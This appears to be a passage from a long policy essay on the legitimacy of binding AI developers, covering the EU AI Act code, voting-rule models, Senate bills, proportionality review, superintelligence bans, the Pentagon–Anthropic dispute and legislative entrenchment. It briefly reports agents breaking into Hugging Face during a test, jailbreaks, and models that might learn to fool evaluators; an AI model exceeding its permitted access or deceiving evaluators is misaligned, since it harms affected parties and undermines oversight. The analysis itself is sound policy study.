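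An open licensing law would probably have been fairer to developers than an informal request for review. It would have to set out what an applicant must prove and how long officials may take, and a company that lost could go to court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how such a law could be vulnerable under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. An informal request avoids most of these challenges, because a company that has agreed to a review has no official decision to challenge in court.

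### The European code and the companies that refused it

The European Union, by contrast, passed the law first and then asked companies to help work out the details. The AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted in 2024, requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce any "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

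These duties are broad, so the act also provides for a code of practice that explains how to meet them. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on July 10, 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Some civil-society groups objected that the companies building the models got their own workshops with the drafters. Their worry about equal treatment is reasonable, although the companies had the technical knowledge the drafters needed.

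OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, but Meta refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and complained that other parts would harm innovation and overreached on copyright.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the AI Act. Meta has the same legal duties as Google but must show in some other way that it meets them. The same applies to xAI on copyright and transparency. California's SB 53 lets a large developer decide much of what it will do and then requires it to do so, whereas the AI Act sets the duties and leaves the developer some choice about how to prove it has met them.

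This arrangement treats dissenters well. If Kaplan was right that the code demands more than the act, Meta can meet the act's demands, skip the rest and defend its position. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has warned that companies outside the code may get more requests for information, but that burden is mild compared with the tax on producers who stayed out of the American coal code of 1935. The Commission can't fine Meta for the refusal itself. The code would become compulsory in practice only if the Commission rejected every alternative to it, so the Commission's response to the first serious alternative from a company will be an important test.

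The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, have experts evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

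Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The company can then challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Anthropic had nothing comparable on June 12. The process is weakest on impartiality, because the Commission helped organize the drafting of the code, investigates possible violations and decides on the penalty. Companies have made the same complaint about its competition cases for decades. Court review helps, though it may come too late for a developer that has had to withdraw a model.

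### How many people must agree

Meta could refuse the code without stopping it, because the AI Act already had enough votes. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock tried to work out how many votes should be enough. They imagined a person choosing a voting rule for a group before she knows which side she will be on in future votes. She expects any rule to have two kinds of drawbacks.

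One is the cost of being overruled, which they called external cost. It is highest when any single member can act for the whole group, and it falls to zero when everyone must agree, because then nobody can impose anything on her. The other is the cost of reaching a decision, which rises as more people have to agree. It rises fastest near unanimity, where each remaining holdout can demand a lot in return for a vote. She should choose the number of required votes, *k*, that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

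Suppose a group has ten voters, *k* of whom must agree. The harm from being overruled is (10 − *k*)² and the burden of reaching a decision is 0.5*k*². The last column of the table shows the total if delay becomes more harmful and the burden rises to 0.7*k*².

| Votes required (*k*) | Cost of being overruled | Cost of deciding | Total | Total when delay costs more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 42.5 |
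| 6 | 16 | 18 | 34 | **41.2** |
| 7 | 9 | 24.5 | **33.5** | 43.3 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 | 36 | 48.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 70 |

If the cost of deciding is *ck*², the total cost is lowest when the group requires *k* = 10 / (1 + *c*) votes. When *c* is 0.5, this gives 6.67, so the group should require seven votes. When delay is more harmful and *c* is 0.7, it gives 5.88, so the group should require six. Simple majority is one of ten possible rules in this model, and it is the best one only if the costs make it so.

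Rapid progress in AI makes delay more harmful, since a group that argues for a year may end up regulating models that nobody uses anymore. This favors requiring a smaller majority, but the burden of the rule matters too. If a rule were twice as burdensome to those it overruled, the first term would double to 2(10 − *k*)², and the best *k* would go back up to 7 even if delay were more harmful. A legislature could reasonably let a bare majority impose a short waiting period but require broader agreement for a permanent ban.

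The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure these costs for a real legislature. The model also counts only voters, so a vote among AI developers would leave out everyone else an accident might hurt.

Its treatment of unanimity is also misleading. The cost of being overruled is zero at *k* = 10 because the group cannot adopt a rule that any member opposes. But one voter can then block a rule that would end a dangerous situation for the other nine, who may suffer more without the rule than the tenth would under it. Buchanan and Tullock considered the harm that people do one another without any collective decision, but they used it mainly to decide which activities a group should regulate at all. The political scientist Douglas Rae treated the failure of a rule that a person wants as equally bad as the passage of a rule she opposes. In 1969 he argued that a person who is as likely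 to favor a proposal as to oppose it has the best chance of getting her way under simple majority rule.

The model also applies less well to someone who already knows how the votes will go. A typical member who expects to win some votes and lose others may accept a rule that leaves her best off on average, but a developer that has lost every vote on AI safety for five years, and expects to lose the next one, has no such reason to accept it.

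### One senator's objection

The US Senate sometimes passes bills by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects, as Belmore (2026) explains in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. On September 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia used it to ask for immediate passage of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. He had introduced the bill with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected.

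The bill would make safety reviews mandatory. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that it would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

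Cruz blocked the bill from passing by unanimous consent, but the Senate did not vote it down. A bill normally goes to a committee, which can hold hearings and amend it. On the floor, ending debate usually takes 60 of the 100 senators, and a simple majority can then pass the bill. Unanimous consent skips these steps. By Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning, it takes almost no effort when nobody objects, but it gives every senator a veto. It suits uncontroversial bills, and two of Warner's other bills passed the Senate that week. A rule that some developers and senators sincerely oppose will rarely pass this way. On September 16, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, had already tried to pass a bill this way that would require an emergency "kill switch" in advanced models. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected because he feared it would cover ordinary medical software and search engines, according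 to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". This was a fair point about impartiality and appeal, given what had happened to Anthropic in June and that the Commerce Department would have both set the standards and reviewed the models. He also said that Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". The bill did not yet have a number when Warner asked the Senate to pass it, so it had received little of the public scrutiny that companies subject to it could expect.

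But the bill would have corrected several faults of the June episode. It would have based the government's power on an AI statute, applied to all frontier developers, and set review periods in advance. If Cruz objected to the lack of judges, he could propose an amendment to add them. He said he was working with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on a separate bill on catastrophic AI risks. He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and those standards would take much longer to negotiate.

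The Senate took no recorded vote on the bill on September 29, so nobody learned whether it had 40 supporters or 70. Warner said he had not met a colleague in either party who thought Congress could stay still, but a senator who wants action may still dislike this proposal. At least one Republican, Josh Hawley, publicly supported mandatory testing before release. A single senator's objection kept the bill from binding the developers that opposed it, and those that wanted it could not tell how close it had come to passing. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill but expected Congress to be away until after the November 3 elections.

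### Do people obey a rule more when they voted for it?

Procedure may also affect whether people comply. The economists Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld tested this in an experiment published in 2006. Each person in a group of three had 20 points and could keep them or put them into a common pot, and each member received half a point for every point in the pot. Keeping all 20 points therefore left a person 10 points better off than contributing them, whatever the others did. A rule told everyone to contribute all 20. In one version, the penalty for breaking it was 14 points, enough to make cheating unprofitable. In another, the penalty was only 4 points, so a selfish person would still cheat and come out 6 points ahead.

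The heavy penalty produced almost full compliance. The light penalty did little when the experimenters imposed it. People contributed a bit under 40% of their points then, but more than 60% when the group had adopted the same penalty by vote. Tyran and Feld found that a successful vote led people to expect others to cooperate, and that people tended to follow the rule when they expected others to.

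Another possible explanation is that groups that vote for a penalty contain more cooperative people, who would also have contributed more under an imposed rule. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman designed an experiment in 2010 to separate the two explanations. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, facing one partner at a time. Two players who cooperated earned 50 points each, and two who defected earned 40 each. If only one defected, that player earned 60 and the other earned 10.

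After ten rounds, they voted on whether to fine a player who defected against a cooperating partner, which would cut the defector's 60 points to 48. The fine made cooperating the better choice for anyone who expected her partner to cooperate, though defecting was still better against a defector. A computer then decided at random whether to count the votes or ignore them and choose the rule itself, and the participants learned which it had done. The researchers could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether the vote or the computer had imposed it.

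In the first round under the fine, 72% of people cooperated if their group had chosen it and 50% if the computer had imposed it. Part of this gap arose because groups that chose the fine had a different mix of people, but a substantial part remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The remaining gap came mainly from people who had voted for the fine, while those who had voted against it showed no clear difference between the two cases.

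That detail matters for unwilling developers because they are in the position of people who voted no, and the experiment gives little reason to expect that losing a vote would make them more obedient. A developer that will cooperate if others do may be reassured when it sees its rivals support a rule, and comply more readily. Dal Bó and Foster, with Kenju Kamei, later ran an experiment in which people did a real task and nobody's earnings depended on anyone else's effort, and voting had no measurable effect. This fits the idea that a vote works by changing what people expect from one another. If so, a vote might help more with a pact on the pace of development, where each company watches its rivals, than with a rule about securing model weights.

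The participants in both experiments were individuals playing for small sums, and each had a vote in a tiny group. In a company, a chief executive may support a rule while engineers under deadline pressure ignore it, and shareholders may care only about the fine. The company also has no vote in the legislature that binds it. It is usually consulted instead, as Meta was in Europe, and neither experiment tested whether being consulted and then overruled makes people more likely to comply.

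## What the rules may demand

Congress could hold public hearings, give its reasons and let every developer appeal, and still pass a rule that nobody should have to obey. For example, it might order every company to delete its models, or make only the smallest companies pay for safety tests. Fair procedures make such rules less likely but can't justify them.

A rule that binds an unwilling developer should prevent serious harm to people who have not accepted the risk, and it should be adopted only if no milder rule would work as well. The more it requires, the stronger the evidence for it should be. It should also treat equally dangerous models alike, require only what developers can do, and respect basic rights such as free speech.

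### Proportionality review

Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries test laws that restrict people's rights by asking a series of questions in a fixed order:

1. Does the law have an important enough aim?
2. Does it help achieve that aim?
3. Would a less restrictive law work about as well?
4. Is the benefit worth the burden that remains?

A court moves on to the next question only if the law passes the current one. This order is useful because the last question depends most on a judge's own values, and many bad laws fail before the court reaches it. American courts use different tests but often examine the same things.

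Germany's Constitutional Court developed this approach in a 1958 case about a pharmacist. Bavaria had refused to let him open a shop because the town already had enough pharmacies. The state argued that too much competition would make pharmacists careless with medicines. The court accepted the aim of protecting public health but thought the state could achieve it by supervising pharmacists. It also required stronger evidence for rules that imposed heavier burdens. A rule about how pharmacists work needed only sensible reasons, but a rule that kept qualified people out of the profession could be justified only by a serious danger that was proven or highly probable.

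When officials weigh a strict rule, they should count only what it adds to a milder one. In the earlier example, a $2 billion wait halves the chance of a $500 billion accident, and a $20 million test prevents one such accident in ten. If the chance of an accident is 0.9%, the wait prevents $2.25 billion of expected damage, for a net gain of $250 million, but the test alone would gain $430 million. The wait becomes the better choice only when the chance is above 0.99%.

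### A duty to disclose

Disclosure is the mildest rule legislators have considered for frontier developers. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains why Anthropic supported it before anything stricter. In 2023 and 2024, the company thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but didn't know exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. A law written then could have required a lot of useless work and missed the worst risks. Anthropic had seen this happen under its own policies. Amodei wrote that unimportant requirements could easily take up 95% of a company's compliance effort.

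Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), released with the essay, proposed a federal disclosure duty. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish their safety policies, their test results and, at least every six months, a report on the risks of their models. They could remove trade secrets and dangerous details but would have to say what kind of information they had left out.

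A disclosure rule like this passes the four questions fairly easily. Even some opponents of precautionary regulation accept such rules. Ball (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, drafted a transparency law partly to avoid a "patchwork of precautionary AI regulations". But disclosure may not achieve enough, because a developer could publish alarming test results and release the model anyway.

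### A power to block a release

By June 2026 Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough, mainly because of what Anthropic's model Mythos Preview had shown about AI and hacking. He compared frontier models to airplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration can keep on the ground. Under his proposal, outside experts would have to test each model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the model posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. Officials could not use this power for any other reason, such as dislike of a model's politics.

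OpenAI had made a milder proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator could not block a release under that plan. A bad review might stop a company with cautious business customers, but it probably wouldn't stop one that expected to earn billions by releasing first. And if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, criticism after the release comes too late. The stricter rule is therefore justified for harms that are severe and hard to reverse.

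Anthropic suggested several ways to limit the agency's power. One would require the agency to sue the developer, except that in emergencies it could issue temporary orders, which would lapse unless a court upheld them. Another would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as an evaluator's finding of a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own assessment of the danger. This would protect developers from arbitrary officials, but it would give evaluators much influence. If a lenient evaluator approved a dangerous model, the agency might be unable to stop it without first proving that the evaluator was unqualified, biased or rushed. Assigning evaluators at random, as Anthropic also suggested, would help because developers could no longer choose the most lenient one.

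A power over releases also would not prevent some dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so blocking a release would not have prevented the break-in.

Developers must also be able to meet the standard. When the government acted against Fable 5 in June, it cited a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied that the same standard, applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, a rule against any serious jailbreak would amount to a ban on new models, and legislators would have to justify it as a ban.

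### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an open ban in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

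The ban would be permanent. The bill would also pause work on every system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, in The Standard, reports that developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems during the pause, and that people who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compared this penalty to the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

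Casar calls superintelligence an "AI superweapon" that no company should be able to build. In WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), he cited a progressive think tank's poll in which about 70% of Americans supported an immediate ban. Some people in the industry agree with him. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks an "existential catastrophe for humanity" is the most likely outcome of the present course. If he is right, no aim is more important than the bill's.

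The bill does worse on the later questions, largely because of what it calls precursors. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that one of these traits is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns hacking. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can do both. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that frontier developers already have.

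The sponsors may want that. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar told journalists the bill targeted recursive self-improvement. But then they have to justify banning systems that people use now, and the danger of a much more capable future system isn't enough evidence for that.

The pause also suits its purpose poorly. It would end when the department had its staff and rules, so a president who disliked either the bill or AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty. Taken literally, the ban on modifying models would stop a developer from repairing a safety flaw.

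Compliance would be difficult too. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would have to decide when improvement across many abilities becomes unacceptable. A researcher who could go to prison needs to know where that point is before she starts training a model, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. A limit on computing power, with tests at fixed stages of training, would let her check whether she was complying.

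Casar has since favored a "skinny bill" that bans only recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support. Better evidence supports this kind of rule. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's help with research. The larger bill never defines recursive self-improvement, but a narrower one would have to. Amodei says models already write most of the code at major AI companies, so the definition would need to distinguish an engineer's coding assistant from a system that runs its own research program.

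Other bills are milder. Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill that would temporarily ban self-improving AI and place auditors in every frontier laboratory, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. It would impose criminal penalties on people who disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an unauthorized system. Representative George Whitesides's bill would only monitor how well frontier systems can do AI research by themselves, according to his office's *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*.

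Monitoring would be the right place to start if officials had time to respond to what they found, but they might not if self-improvement could become uncontrollable within weeks. Congress could therefore combine monitoring with a temporary limit that would take effect automatically once the monitoring showed a specified rate of acceleration.

### When the odds are in dispute

Townhall's *Bernie Sanders Is Set to Declare AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) objects to the ban on the more basic ground that nobody knows what AI will become, and uncertainty "isn't evidence of catastrophe". It accuses Sanders of risking a real recession to avoid a hypothetical disaster, and says that incidents described as rogue AI mostly trace back to human choices.

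If anything, that last point supports regulation, since laws can change what humans choose. The argument about uncertainty is partly right, because a small chance of disaster doesn't justify every possible precaution. But a legislature can act on a 1% chance of extinction without predicting extinction, just as people insure their houses without predicting a fire.

Supporters of precaution have disagreed about how far it goes. The Rio Declaration of 1992 said that governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, by a group of scientists and activists, went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replied in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that regulation creates risks too. For instance, a pause in AI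 development might delay a cure for a disease. A rule against every step that could do serious harm might therefore forbid both regulation and inaction.

Comparing specific options avoids this problem. Suppose a model will produce benefits worth 10 if it is safe and damage worth 1,000 if it isn't. Society can release it now, ban it forever, or spend 2 on a year of testing and release it only if it passes. The table gives the expected value of each choice, first with a test that catches every dangerous model and then with one that misses half.

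| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release now | Wait, perfect test | Wait, test that misses half | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **8.99** | 7.99 | 7.49 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 4.95 | **7.95** | 5.45 | 0 |
| 2% | −10.2 | **7.8** | −2.2 | 0 |

With a perfect test, a permanent ban is better than waiting only if the chance of danger is above 80%, but with the weaker test the threshold falls to about 1.6%. The numbers are invented, but they show that the case for a permanent ban depends heavily on whether we can trust the tests. Someone who expects good tests can think AI very dangerous and still prefer a temporary pause, while someone who thinks models will learn to fool their evaluators has a reason to support a ban even if they think danger is fairly unlikely.

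Developers and legislators should share the burden of proof. Developers control the models and the records, so they should have to produce the evidence, as drug companies do before they sell a medicine. Legislators should have to show that the rule fits the danger. A law that made developers prove their models could never cause a disaster would be another hidden ban, since nobody can prove that about any powerful technology.

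Some precautions are worth taking before anyone knows how likely the danger is. LawAI, a research institute, assumes that governments will need years to build the capacity to oversee transformative AI, and so must start before it arrives. Hiring experts and building test facilities costs much less than a pause in AI development, and a government can reverse these steps if the danger turns out to be small.

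### Speech and property

Developers can argue that some of these rules violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that this protection covers source code, because programmers use code to communicate ideas. But courts let the government regulate what a program does. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. A file of model weights expresses much less to a human reader than source code does, so courts would probably uphold a limit on releasing dangerous weights if it applied regardless of the opinions a model expresses.

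Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a case about a teenager's suicide, said she was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that stage. Even if the answers have no speaker, the people who read them have an interest in receiving information. A rule against detailed instructions for making a virus would interfere with that interest very little, while a rule against "harmful" political answers would do so a great deal. That difference is another reason to name the risks in the statute.

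Disclosure duties raise a different problem, because they force companies to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. A law that requires an AI developer to publish test results is less likely to violate the First Amendment than one that requires it to publish its opinions on controversial subjects. The six-monthly risk reports fall in between, since they contain both measurements and judgments.

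Developers have a weaker objection based on property rights. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer complained that his state's ban on alcohol had destroyed most of his brewery's value. The Supreme Court held that Kansas owed him no compensation, because nobody has a right to use property in ways the legislature finds harmful to the public. Trade secrets have more protection. The Court held in 1984 that the government might have to pay a pesticide maker if it published the company's secret data after promising to keep the data confidential. Anthropic's proposal avoids most of this problem by letting developers remove trade secrets from public reports.

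The superintelligence bill goes much further. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies could forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected to a violation. It may be fair to take a dangerous model from someone who knowingly broke the law, but this is harder to defend when a developer misjudged a vague definition.

A company that runs its model on its own servers can switch it off if a new danger appears, but a developer that publishes its model's weights can't recall the copies other people have downloaded. It therefore can't obey an order to restrict the model after release. Regulators can reasonably ask this developer for more testing before release, because a mistake would be permanent, but they shouldn't punish it later for failing to do something impossible.

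### Whether the rules protect big companies

Critics suspect that the largest developers want regulation because smaller rivals can't afford it. AI Central, a newsletter, argued that the September accord required safety teams and auditors that its signatories already had. If Congress turned the accord into law, open-weight developers and mid-sized competitors would have to start from nothing. FTC chair Ferguson has likewise described the companies' safety campaign as a moat to keep competitors out.

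Fixed costs do favor large companies. A compliance cost of $10 million a year is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion. But AI Central gives no figures for what the accord's requirements would cost, and good measurements of compliance costs for frontier AI are scarce.

Evidence from privacy law suggests the worry is reasonable. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites when the European Union began enforcing its data protection law in 2018. The sites cut their outside technology suppliers by 15%, and dropped small suppliers more often than large ones. The market became 17% more concentrated by the researchers' measure. But the number of suppliers recovered by the end of the year, and the privacy law covered small companies as well as large ones.

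Anthropic's proposal would exempt most small developers. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $300 million research budget would have no obligations under it, however much computing power it used. The exemption answers much of the objection that safety rules treat small developers unfairly, but it also treats equally dangerous models differently, since a model that can help make a biological weapon is just as dangerous if a small company built it. Anthropic itself expects the computing power needed for dangerous models to fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may become necessary. Public money for testing would then be fairer to small developers than an exemption, because it would lower their costs without leaving their models untested.

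CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that modest state rules that mirror industry practice have become law, while stricter ones have failed. This could be because big companies are shaping the rules to suit themselves, or because legislators prefer rules that somebody has already tried.

The charge fits some proposals, but not the superintelligence bill, which would hurt the leading developers more than anyone. It also can't show that a rule is unnecessary, since a company can profit from a rule that saves lives. When an established company proposes a rule, legislators should ask, as the German court did with the pharmacies, whether a cheaper version would protect the public equally well.

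### When the state wants fewer limits

If a government may impose safety limits on a developer, it might also claim the right to remove limits the developer has set itself. The US Department of Defense came close to this in its dispute with Anthropic. The department began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 and insisted that September on having it for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court filing, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company gave up all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

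The Pentagon replied that a private vendor should not dictate how the military uses a tool it has bought. On February 27, 2026, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains that the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries, and that the designation required military contractors to cut commercial ties with the company.

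The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that officials had punished the company for criticizing them and had given it no chance to respond. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she wrote that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

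On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks. The majority judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but thought the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covered.

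Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. No decision was known by early December. The Pentagon could therefore still bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, while Lin's ruling against the other designation remained in force.

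Nobody in this dispute denied that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. If it wants a model without Anthropic's restrictions, it can buy one from another company. Making contractors drop Anthropic altogether goes well beyond that. Days before the designation, Hegseth had also proposed compelling Anthropic to supply its technology, which is closer to the reverse of a safety rule. He proposed doing this under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defense.

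The four questions apply to that kind of order too. The government could say it wants to protect soldiers who might die if a model refused a task in combat, which is a serious aim. But as long as another company will sell it a suitable model, the government has a less restrictive way to pursue that aim. The order would be easier to defend if Claude were the only system that could stop an attack already under way.

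Endangering people is also different from declining to help. A developer that releases an unsafe model puts others at risk, while one that won't assist with surveillance usually leaves them no worse off. But governments do sometimes forbid refusals. Hospitals must treat emergencies, and hotels may not turn guests away because of their race. In those cases refusal seriously harms the person turned away, and a legislature has prohibited it. The Pentagon, by contrast, made its demand as a customer negotiating a contract, which gave it no more right to an unrestricted product than any other buyer has.

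Anthropic can't rely on a general right to decide what its models may do, since it wants the government to be able to block them. Its better argument is that officials punished it for speaking and didn't hear its side. Officials who would do that could also misuse a power over releases, so a developer in Anthropic's position has good reason to want that power limited to named risks, with the same standard for every company and a court that can overrule the agency.

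## Later governments and foreign developers, who had no vote

The argument for an equal say applies to an American developer because its staff and owners could vote for the Congress that overruled it. It is harder to apply to people who had no vote. A Congress elected in 2040 may inherit an AI law that its voters never supported, and a company in India may lose access to AI chips because of a treaty India did not join.

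### Making a law hard to repeal

Most laws outlast the legislators who pass them, but a later majority can repeal them. Entrenchment makes repeal harder. A legislature might require a two-thirds vote to repeal an AI law, or try to put the law into the constitution. In the United States, a constitutional amendment usually requires the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. A government can also write the rule into a treaty, so that a later government would break a promise to other countries by abandoning it. Or it can put the rule under an independent agency whose heads a president can't easily dismiss.

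Treaties and agencies give less protection than they seem to. Congress can override a treaty within the United States by passing a later law, and presidents have left treaties without asking Congress. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after President George W. Bush said it hindered defense against terrorists and hostile states (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). An agency needs money from each new Congress. Sánchez-Cuenca adds that giving an agency more freedom makes the commitment more believable, but also makes the agency more likely to use its power against the legislature that created it.

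American courts do not let a legislature shield an ordinary statute from repeal by later legislatures. In *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879), the Supreme Court held that Ohio's legislature could move a county seat that an earlier law had "permanently established" at Canfield.

Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argued for discarding this rule. Their example is a law that bans bicycles from a park and adds that only a two-thirds majority can repeal the ban. A later majority might repeal the added clause first, so the two-thirds requirement has to cover that clause as well as the ban. Even then, legislators could order the police to ignore cyclists, or close the park and reopen it as a "recreational area". Similarly, a Congress that disliked an AI testing rule could leave it in place and stop paying the inspectors. Posner and Vermeule are not very troubled by this, because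 judges have to detect evasion of every other kind of law too.

Their strongest argument for AI is that other people will rely on a government that can bind itself. A lender may charge less interest if a future government can't easily repudiate the debt. Suppose a developer could build a $300 million testing center that would cut its cost of complying with a safety law by $100 million a year. The center would pay for itself only if the law lasted at least three years, so the developer may not build it if an election in two years might bring repeal.

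Posner and Vermeule also think entrenchment is no worse than other methods legislatures use to shape the future, such as creating agencies. Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish formal entrenchment, such as a two-thirds rule, from functional entrenchment, in which politicians protect a policy by changing who votes or who decides. Politicians can do this by redrawing electoral districts or moving a decision to an international body.

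The legal scholar Michael Klarman, whom Posner and Vermeule quote, objected that entrenchment is "inconsistent with the democratic principle that present majorities rule themselves". John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport argued that a law stopping a later Congress from acting works like a constitutional amendment, which Congress has no power to make by itself. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) reproduces their argument.

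Klarman's objection is strongest when a bare majority entrenches a law. If 51 senators pass a law that takes 67 votes to repeal, 34 later senators can keep it in force against the other 66. The original 51 have then given their own opinion more weight than that of the later 66. Requiring 67 votes to pass the law as well would treat earlier and later senators alike, but few strict AI laws would pass.

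Entrenching a numerical limit would be especially unwise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, and an entrenched limit of 10²⁴ would no longer cover it.

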